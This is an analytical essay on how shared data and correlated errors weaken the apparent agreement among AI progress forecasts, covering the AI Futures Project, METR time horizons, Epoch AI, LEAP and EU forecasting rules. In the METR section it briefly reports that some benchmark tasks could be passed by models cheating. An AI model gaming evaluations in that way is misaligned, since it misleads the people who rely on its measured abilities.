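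But they also found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news. Jiang and Chen found in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* that stock analysts on average give their private information too much weight. Analysts do this most when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus, which suggests that incentives play a part. Such overreaction makes individual forecasts worse but partly corrects the average, so the best adjustment in practice may be smaller than the theory suggests.

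Those corrections require a history of forecasts or a known shared signal. The methods in Palley and Soll (2019), *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, require neither. People give their own forecast and also guess the average of everyone else's. In the example, each person expects the others to have private evidence roughly in line with their own forecast, and knows that the others gave half the weight to the trend line. Their guess is therefore midway between the trend line and their own forecast, and the guesses average 61.5. The average forecast is higher, at 63, which shows that the group's private evidence points upwards. Palley and Soll's simplest method, the minimal pivot, adds this gap of 1.5 to the average forecast, giving 64.5. That corrects most but not all of the error. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a stronger correction.

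The minimal pivot has also worked with real people. Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* describes three experiments, one that controlled what information people shared and two on real-world questions. Overall, the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the plain average. Palley and Soll had people estimate how often a biased coin would land heads, and found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. It may therefore be less useful for forecasts of very unlikely events.

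All these corrections can make the forecast less accurate if the supposedly private evidence is shared. Suppose the ten people all adjusted their forecasts because of the same rumour, which was about as reliable as the trend line. The plain average would then correctly give the rumour and the trend line half the weight each, and its typical error would be 2.8 points. Giving the rumour ten elevenths of the weight would raise that error to 3.7 points. Palley and Soll's method avoids this mistake if people realise that everyone heard the rumour. They would then expect the others to forecast 63 too, so there would be no gap to correct.

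### When the outside forecast is less accurate

Forecasters with different information often differ in accuracy too. Clemen credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the first general model for combining several forecasts. For an insider with typical error σᵢ and an outsider with typical error σₒ, the best weight on the outside forecast is

w = (σᵢ² − rσᵢσₒ) ÷ (σᵢ² + σₒ² − 2rσᵢσₒ)

and the inside forecast gets the rest. The top line is zero when r = σᵢ ÷ σₒ, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. At that correlation, the outside forecast adds nothing to the best combination.

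The table assumes that the insider's typical error is 4 points and the outsider's is 5, so the ratio is 0.8.

| Error correlation | Best weight on outside forecast | Typical error with best weights | Typical error of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | −40% | 3.9 | 4.4 |

If an outsider copies the insider's forecast and adds a random error of typically 3 points, the outsider's typical error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is exactly 0.8. The outside forecast is then the inside forecast plus noise, which is why it adds nothing at that correlation. In the terms of the regressions above, the inside forecast encompasses it.

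When the correlation is above 0.8, the best weight on the outsider's forecast is negative, because the outsider's errors are mostly larger versions of the insider's. If the insider forecasts 60 and the outsider 65, the insider is probably a little too high as well, and the best estimate is 58. The Federal Reserve data gave a negative weight like this for commercial inflation forecasts. Bates and Granger considered negative weights anomalous, and there's rarely much reason to use one. Here it would reduce the typical error only from 4.0 to 3.9, even if the correlation were known exactly.

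When one forecaster is clearly better, a plain average can be less accurate than that forecaster alone. In this example, averaging beats the insider alone only if the correlation is below 0.575. Clemen's review includes a study of economic forecasts in which a combination did worse than a single forecast, which can happen when one forecast is much more precise than the others. Another study in the review used Clemen and Winkler's method on forecasts of US national output. For the current quarter, one forecast from an economic model was useful, but adding a second apparently wasn't.

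### What agreement shows

Two forecasters who share data can disagree as much as two independent ones, so how closely they agree doesn't show whether they are independent. Two of the ten forecasters in the example, who each have a typical error of 2.8 points and share the trend line, would typically differ by 2.8 points. Two fully independent forecasters with typical errors of 2 points would differ by the same amount. But the average of the independent pair would have a typical error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the pair that shared the trend line.

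Forecasters can agree because they share data or because they are all accurate. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. They all had the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The formula for the effective number uses the correlation between errors, so it would be a mistake to put 0.60 into it. Perfect forecasters would make no errors, but their forecasts would still have a correlation of 1.

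Forecasters may also copy each other. *Copycats and Common Swings* (Gallo, Granger and Jeon, 2002) found that economic forecasters are drawn towards the group's published average from the previous period. The evidence on stock analysts is mixed. *The financial analyst forecasting literature* (Ramnath, Rock and Shane, 2008) lists several studies that found copying and one that found analysts leaning away from the consensus.

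A narrow spread of forecasts doesn't prove certainty either. In the example, the ten forecasts differ only because of the private evidence, so they would agree just as closely if the trend line's typical error were 12 points instead of 4 and nobody knew it. Ramnath and colleagues cite a mathematical model of analysts' forecasts that also implies disagreement can fall without uncertainty falling.

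Agreement between forecasters is some evidence of accuracy. Clemen cites a study of accounting predictions in which more agreement generally went with greater accuracy. But agreement can't replace finding out what the forecasters knew and where they learned it.

### Which errors a second analysis can catch

An outsider who has only the developer's data can still add some accuracy. Suppose flaws in the data cause a typical error of 2 points that all analysts share, and each analyst's own mistakes cause a separate typical error of 2 points. The analysts' total errors again correlate at 0.5, so averaging two analyses reduces the typical error from 2.8 points to 2.4. Averaging more analyses can't reduce it below 2, because they all share the error from the data.

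People with identical evidence make different errors partly because they weigh it differently. Broomell and Budescu model both this and random mistakes, and they find that adding a judge typically helps more than adding a piece of evidence. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging several experts' estimates usually helped much more than averaging one expert's estimates from several methods. The experts were estimating correlations, so the result may not hold for every kind of forecast. A developer would probably gain more by asking someone else for a forecast than by checking its own with a second method. According to Clemen's review, human forecasters' estimates of the chance of rain contained information that statistical forecasts lacked, although the forecasters didn't make full use of the statistical forecasts.

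A second analyst can also find and correct a mistake, which is much better than averaging it with a correct answer. A commenter found the mistake in LEAP's 23% figure without any new data, and anyone who repeated Amodei's calculations could have found the mistake in his 300-gigawatt figure.

The table shows which errors each kind of check can catch.

| Error | Repeating the calculation | New analyst, same data | Separately collected data | Waiting for the outcome |
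|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic | yes | yes | may reveal a gap but not its cause | only if the slip is large |
| Wrong model, such as a trend that won't last | no | yes, unless the analyst makes the same assumption | sometimes | yes |
| Choices that favour the developer's interests | no | yes, if the analyst can see the choices and has no stake | yes | only over many forecasts |
| Unrepresentative or selectively released data | no | rarely | yes, unless the new data have the same fault | yes |
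| Surprise that no existing evidence pointed to | no | no | no | yes, but too late |

A developer's interests can bias a forecast by influencing how the developer analyses its data or which results it releases. An outsider with the same data can check the analysis, for example by starting a trend at a different date. But if those interests influenced which results the developer released, even an honest, careful outside analysis will have the same bias. A faulty benchmark causes the same problem even if nobody intended it. If its tasks are much tidier than real work, everyone who extends its trend will overestimate what AI can do at work, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the estimate.

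### Why the correlation is hard to estimate

Past forecasts rarely provide a precise estimate of r, which the formulas require. Suppose two forecasters' errors on ten independent questions have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.86. Across that interval, the two forecasts could be worth from 2.5 down to 1.1 independent forecasts, and with the typical errors of 4 and 5 points above, the best weight on the outsider could be from 41% down to −18%. With 30 questions, the interval for the correlation would still run from 0.17 to 0.73. For AI forecasts it would usually be wider, because the outcomes are rarely independent.

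It's often better not to estimate the weights from past correlations. Clemen reports a simulation in which, with fewer than 30 observations, treating two forecasts of similar accuracy as independent gave better combinations than using their estimated correlation. Large comparisons on real economic data also favoured ignoring correlations when setting weights. Simple averages were often the best or nearly the best method, and Clemen lists the reason as an open question.

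Ignoring the correlation is much less safe when estimating the combined forecast's accuracy than when choosing the weights. Suppose the true correlation between the insider's and outsider's errors is 0.5, but a reader assumes it is zero. The reader gives the outsider 39% of the weight instead of 29%, and the typical error is 3.8 points either way. But the reader calculates a typical error of only 3.1 points, and so will be too confident in the combined forecast.

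Knowing how the forecasters reached their answers can be more informative than a short record of outcomes. In the example of the ten forecasters, the correlation of 0.5 came entirely from what evidence each person used, how reliable it was and how much weight they gave it. Forecasters rarely publish all of that, but many name their main sources. A reader who finds that ten forecasts rely on the same trend line can then avoid treating it as ten independent pieces of evidence.

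## Which outside AI forecasts share data with developers or with one another?

Most well-known outside forecasts of AI progress rely on a few sources: METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's databases and the figures developers publish about themselves. An outside forecast that uses the same data as a developer's forecast would share any errors in that data, so it could expose only the developer's other errors.

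### One forecaster, three methods

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update that forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him basically the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident in it.

The uplift method depends heavily on data from Anthropic, which supplied both the survey results and the benchmark scores used to correct them. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters thought this pace was exaggerated because Claude Mythos Preview had scored above the long-term trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. They recalculated as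 if the model had come out later, when the old trend would have reached its score, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months.

Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to his co-author Eli Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt. He estimated current uplift at 2x, drawing on Anthropic's survey, METR's measurements and a private estimate of 1.7x from Greenblatt. With these values, the project's simple formula put the Automated Coder 21 months away. It would be 9 months away with Anthropic's 4x and the corrected 3.5 months, and 24 months away with Greenblatt's 1.7x and Kokotajlo's five months.

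The correction also relied on Anthropic's earlier view that its index had made a one-time jump. In November the company concluded that a lasting change of slope fitted the index better. If that's right, the old trend was the wrong baseline for Mythos Preview, and uplift was doubling faster than every 3.5 months.

The forecasters suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift, but argued that this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the bias had been growing. That is true if staff exaggerate the extra speed by a constant proportion, since halving both extra speeds, 0.25 and 3, leaves the same number of doublings between them. But the number of doublings is sensitive to the small early figure. If the first survey had found 1.5x instead of 1.25x, there would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

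The revenue method uses quite different data. The leading developer's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and customers' spending doesn't depend on what Anthropic's staff think of Claude. But the forecasters still had to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The time-horizon method needs a similar guess about the length of task that an Automated Coder could do. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo cut his figure from three years to one in the spring because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

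Kokotajlo and his two co-authors therefore each set the key numbers for all three of their own forecasts. Someone impressed by Claude might, for that one reason, choose a high current uplift, a low revenue threshold and a short required horizon. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift numbers.

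The three methods also share the AI Futures Model. Each method helps determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the model then projects when a developer will have that much. It uses the same growth in chips and staff for all three, so an error in those inputs would shift all three dates together. Brendan Halstead, the third author, said that the inputs dated from December 2025 and that he had since begun to expect more spending on AI.

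The agreement between the three methods is still some evidence. METR's tasks, staff surveys and sales figures could have pointed to very different years, and a scoring fault in METR's tasks wouldn't raise Anthropic's revenue. The true correlation between the methods' errors is unknown, but if it were 0.7, the three together would provide about as much information as 1.25 independent forecasts, slightly more than one forecast would.

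Kokotajlo saw another match in the dates from grading *AI 2027*: mid-2027 or, if progress is somewhat slower, early 2028. This match adds less evidence because he co-wrote the scenario and the grading again uses revenue and uplift. He moved his forecast by only a month because of it.

These forecasts also use developers' opinions directly. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project noted that some AI company researchers expected automated research sooner than the project did, and counted this as weak evidence for an earlier date. The reasoning is sound, because if nobody at the companies expected automated research before 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt such a date. But a reader who averages the project's forecast with the developers' own counts the developers' opinions twice.

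### What a fault in METR's tasks would do

Forecasters on both sides of the main disagreements use METR's time horizons. Greenblatt extended them to argue against Anthropic's date for powerful AI, and Anthropic extended them to argue that AI would soon do week-long tasks. LEAP asked its panel to forecast them. Ajeya Cotra, whose January forecast used them, now works at METR, as she mentions in Planned Obsolescence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the AI Futures Model before the August update, used time horizons alone to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. METR's Thomas Kwa then built a simpler model based on that one, with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Because Kwa's model is based on the other, agreement between them would be only weak evidence for either.

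In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depend on its methods. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on the full task set but only 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model did extremely well. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks. Anthropic said no, but METR's measurement relies on the developer's word for this. METR thinks the gap just shows how much a few tasks can matter, which is plausible because the model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere.

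Task lengths are also uncertain. When nobody has completed a task while being timed, a researcher estimates how long it would take, and only about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than their assigned lengths, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

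METR's curve-fitting method can lower a model's estimated time horizon even if its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that even large measurement errors change forecast dates fairly little, because the trend is so steep. That is true of a constant error but not of one that grows as models take on longer tasks. Suppose METR measures a horizon of 12 hours, doubling every four months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year.

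- If the measurements are right, it will take 30 months.
- If the true horizon has always been 30% below the measured one, it will take 32 months.
- If last year's measurement was right but today's true horizon is 30% below the measured one, the true doubling time is 4.8 months and it will take 38 months.

The last case is more worrying because METR expects noisy task lengths to inflate the time horizons of the most capable models in particular.

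A fault of that kind would make every forecast that extends the trend come out too early, and the forecasts would still agree with each other. Comparing forecasts with the outcome might not expose the fault either, because LEAP's panel was forecasting the horizon that METR would report. A faulty task set could distort both the forecast and the reported horizon, so the forecast could still look accurate.

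A milder version of this has already happened. METR changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that models could pass by cheating, and added longer ones. Partly because of the new series, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models and Kokotajlo's lower requirement also contributed, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from METR's revision.

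METR's series also has gaps, which affect everyone who uses it. METR warns that it doesn't measure every model, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without results.

Forecasters who share METR's series can still reach different answers. The AI Futures Project's median for full automation of coding moved later by three to five years between April and December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the shift more to changes in the model than to new evidence. It also says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. If two forecasters make different modeling choices and still agree, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had extended the same trend line.

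METR's measurements can be checked against others. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. A scoring fault in METR's tasks is unlikely to explain both. However, both scales mostly use tidy problems with clear answers, so neither would show if forecasters were overestimating AI's ability to do messy work.

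In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt cited METR's time horizons, which doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, and separate evidence from demonstrations in which AI completed very large programming tasks. A mistake in METR's task set wouldn't affect what he saw in the demonstrations, although they were also of work that is easy to check.

### Funding, access and people

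OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed problems weren't told this, and that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. That announcement led later respondents to AI Digest's survey to give higher forecasts.

OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers, so its score is weaker outside evidence of mathematical ability than a similar score from a developer without access would be. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and it makes no difference to a forecaster who only wants to predict the published score.

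Meta caused a different problem with LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. Sarma and colleagues describe how the company submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the version it released. Anyone who extended the leaderboard's trend would have used the score of a model the public didn't have.

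Epoch AI and developers use each other's data. Anthropic built its internal index with Epoch AI's method and mostly Epoch AI's data on models, so if the method has a flaw, both indexes probably have it. Epoch AI in turn uses scores that developers publish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For five of those benchmarks, every score came from developers' documents.

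Even so, Anthropic's reporting probably doesn't explain the whole result. Much of the jump came from four benchmarks. Only one was Anthropic's own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran another. Readers can therefore use an index like this to check a developer's claims, as long as the index's makers say where each score came from.

Developers' employees also sit on expert panels, but this is probably a minor problem for LEAP, where they made up 20 of the 339 experts. Even if all 20 expected faster progress than everyone else, removing them would only move the median to the full panel's 47th percentile. Shared information probably matters more, since the other 319 experts follow the same model releases and published trends.

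Many of the outside forecasters know each other's work well. Greenblatt gave the AI Futures Project an uplift estimate, and he also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and others, according to the AI Futures Project's list of publications. Kokotajlo and Cotra gave feedback on Sarma and colleagues' review, which discusses both of their forecasts. LEAP's policy experts include staff of Epoch AI and of RAND, the research organisation that published the review. Few people study the subject closely, and talking to each other probably makes each of them more accurate, but it also makes them more likely to make the same errors.

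### Where compute forecasts get their numbers

Forecasts of computing power rely on company figures more than is apparent from their equations. The Direct Approach, for example, relies on a scaling law to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need (Epoch AI, *Direct Approach Interactive Model*). Developers published the best-known scaling laws, including the one by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. An outsider who uses one of these laws relies on a developer's experiments, though academic researchers can repeat the smaller ones.

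Estimates of the compute used in past training runs also depend on company data. When Epoch AI works from hardware details, it gets the number of chips and the training time from the developer, if disclosed, and the chips' peak speed from the chipmaker's documentation. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of that peak speed, and Epoch AI estimates the share from comparable models when the developer doesn't report it. If two analysts both assume 40% when the true share is 30%, their estimates will agree, but both will be a third too high.

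Together, these estimates produce one of the field's most widely used trends, four- to sixfold annual growth since 2010 in the compute used to train leading models. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as highly robust. Because the growth is so large, errors of a third in the estimates barely affect the trend over fifteen years, but they matter a lot in comparisons of two developers' latest models.

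Revenue forecasts also rely on data about the developers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses Epoch AI's data on leading AI companies, with revenue of about $20 billion a year growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but they give it some weight. Although the sales belong to the companies whose forecasts an outsider might want to check, they are better evidence than a company's predictions because customers have paid.

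Chipmakers' sales guidance partly reflects developers' forecasts, so it is not a fully separate source. Suppose a developer expects to need a million chips and orders them. The chipmaker raises its guidance, and an analyst uses the guidance to forecast chip supply. If the developer then cites the analyst's forecast as support for its own, that support traces back to the developer's order. The guidance does add the chipmaker's judgement about whether it can make the chips and whether the customer will pay.

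Sarma and colleagues see the same circularity in overall AI investment. Large technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which is in effect a forecast that AI will be worth the money. But the biggest investors are often also the companies making the boldest predictions, and some may be investing mainly because they fear falling behind. Satellite images and building permits are a better check on companies' plans because they don't depend on companies' announcements.

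### Language models as forecasters

People increasingly use AI models to make forecasts, but the evidence so far suggests that asking several developers' models adds little independent opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The correlation was no lower when the study excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

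Part of that correlation would exist without any shared data, because the study measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they shared no data. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the models seem unusually alike, but those figures come from different research and the comparison may not be exact.

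Newer models show the same pattern. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained specifically for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable.

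Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it helped the team because its forecasts were less like the others'. Kimi K2.5 was left out because its forecasts resembled Gemini's, even though it comes from a Chinese developer. Models from different developers can therefore make similar forecasts. The exact numbers are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, and because all the models used the same system for gathering evidence.

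This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they were more accurate models or came from the same developer. Those weren't forecasting questions, but the finding suggests that the best models, which forecasters are most likely to use, are the least independent of one another.

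Human forecasters could pick up these errors by consulting the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Before ChatGPT, people's errors followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors do, which suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. This evidence is thin because it covers only five topics.

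### RAND's two views of independence

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models "independent" approaches. All three have moved towards earlier dates for AGI, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a stronger signal than any one alone. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share "social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors".

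The two statements are easier to reconcile if "independent" describes the forecasting methods rather than the evidence. A mistake in a compute model's equations wouldn't change how researchers answer a survey, so the common shift is unlikely to come from the quirks of one method. But survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw the same AI models released. Their agreement shows that they all noticed fast progress, but it doesn't show that each found separate evidence of where that progress will lead.

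The review's ratings are harder to defend. They are supposed to reflect each signal's consistency and independence, but capital investment gets the top rating even though it is described in the text as circular. The review also has an unusual link to the companies it discusses, because GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised. RAND disclosed this, and it doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

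The table lists the main data behind each forecast or estimate and what it can check.

| Forecast or estimate | Main data | Source of the data | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, uplift method | staff surveys, capability index, uplift estimates | mostly Anthropic; also Greenblatt and METR | whether a developer's forecast follows from its own figures |
| AI Futures Project, revenue method | sales and ECI scores | AI companies and Epoch AI | whether customers' spending supports claims about capability |
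| Greenblatt's and Cotra's trend forecasts | time horizons | METR | a developer's claims about coding, but not METR's tasks |
| LEAP's time-horizon forecasts | time horizons and panellists' judgement | METR and the panel | how informed people expect the trend to continue |
| FrontierMath forecasts | benchmark scores | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's funding | progress in mathematics, best shown by developers without access to the problems |
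| Epoch AI's training-compute trend | chip numbers, training times, chip speeds | developers and chipmakers | whether a compute plan fits past growth |
| Epoch AI's data-centre estimates | satellite images and permits | image providers and public records | whether a company is building what it announced |
| Several AI models' forecasts | training text and search results | largely the same public sources | slips by one model, but few errors that they share |

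## How could comparisons be arranged so that they add information?

Most overlaps between forecasts are accidental, because forecasters use whatever data they can get. Someone who designs a comparison can decide who forecasts, what evidence they see beforehand and when they see each other's numbers. The European Union already asks developers for forecasts, which are one side of such a comparison.

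### The EU's forecasting rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list.

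Each company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that divides serious risks into tiers. Measure 1.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys and combined forecasts produced with other developers. Measure 3.1 lists forecasts of trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency as evidence companies can use to assess risks.

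Signatories must also keep their frameworks up to date and log the changes in each version. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore collect from each company the series of dated forecasts that the statistical tests of accuracy require.

The signatories discuss the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. In March 2026 the taskforce considered having developers answer forecasting questions twice a year, with the answers pooled and anonymised. Signatories asked about the frequency and what the exercise would mean for compliance. The idea doesn't seem to have got much further. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes July talks about monitoring released models and about web crawlers, but no decision on forecasts.

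### What a pool of developers would hide

Under Measure 1.1, each company writes its own tiers, so the companies don't all forecast the same event. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that come partly from the developers and are hard to compare. One company's next tier might be a model that helps novices make a weapon, while another's might be a model that helps experts, and the median of their dates wouldn't forecast either event. Pooling forecasts would require a separate set of questions, worded the same for everyone.

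Even then, the average may be the wrong number for a regulator, who mainly needs to know whether any developer will pass a dangerous threshold. Suppose five developers each give themselves a 20% chance of passing it next year. The average is 20%, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if the five outcomes are independent. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 20%. The average doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

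Anonymity also prevents the AI Office from seeing whether the company with the strongest model gave the earliest date, and nobody can later work out which developer forecasts well. It may not protect the companies much. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and in a group that small a rival could often guess who gave an unusual answer.

The developers' answers would be partly independent, since each company has unreleased models that the others haven't seen. But they all follow the same published benchmarks and one another's releases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five developers' forecasts would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Later rounds could add less information, because the Code lets each company use the pool in its own estimate. If three companies forecast 2027, 2029 and 2031, and each then moves halfway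 towards the average, their forecasts become 2028, 2029 and 2030. The companies would look more certain without having learned anything about AI.

Developers also have a reason to give safe answers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from them and fine them if the information is misleading. It sent its first formal requests that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An honest forecast that turns out wrong shouldn't count as misleading, and under the Code the AI Office will treat information about future plans as subject to change. Still, a company's lawyers would probably prefer "between 2027 and 2033" to "60% by the end of 2027", because the first is almost impossible to get wrong and the Code allows it without a probability.

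The plan's biggest weakness is that it has no outside forecast. If every developer expects a threshold in 2029, the AI Office can't tell from the pool whether that reflects private evidence or a shared habit of thought. A panel such as LEAP could supply an outside forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that its median expert in late 2025 expected the world's hyperscale (very large) data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2030. OpenAI alone plans to have 30. The two figures may not count capacity in the same way, but if both are roughly right, one company will be using about a third of the total. That share seems high, and it ought to prompt both OpenAI and the forecasters to explain their figures.

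The panel might not be more accurate than the developers. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

### What earlier exercises found

In 2024, Google DeepMind had professional forecasters predict the results of its dangerous-capability tests. A developer that does this can compare its own expectations with an outside forecast and check both against the test results.

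In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot to find test results that would bring forecasters closer to agreement. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

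The forecasters then answered again for several imaginary test results. These are the medians for the most useful one.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

METR concluded that watching for this result would resolve most of the disagreement. That's true if AI passes, but the gap could widen if AI fails. The superforecasters' overall 8% has to be an average of their forecasts for the two cases, so if they say 18% after a pass, they must say less than 8% after a failure. The experts barely moved after a pass. Unless they were already nearly certain of one, a failure would barely move them either. (This is only approximate, because medians needn't combine the way one person's probabilities do.)

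Other results would have helped less. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected it by 2027. Even a threefold speed-up wouldn't have settled their disagreement about its consequences. The experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed the speed-up, both groups raised their figures, but the figures stayed far apart. Their written explanations suggest that one reason is that experts generally took such a speed-up to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did.

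With 8 and 10 respondents, one changed answer can move a median noticeably, and METR treats the results only as suggestive. No developer submitted a company forecast. The pilot is more useful for learning how to ask for forecasts than for predicting what will happen.

A larger study surveyed the same people before and after a real result. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists' forecasts were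 the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters overestimated what AI would do, although most of the large errors in benchmark forecasts have been underestimates.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic moved into a much narrower range. But they received both kinds of information at once, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group. A better design would present the results and the other forecasts separately.

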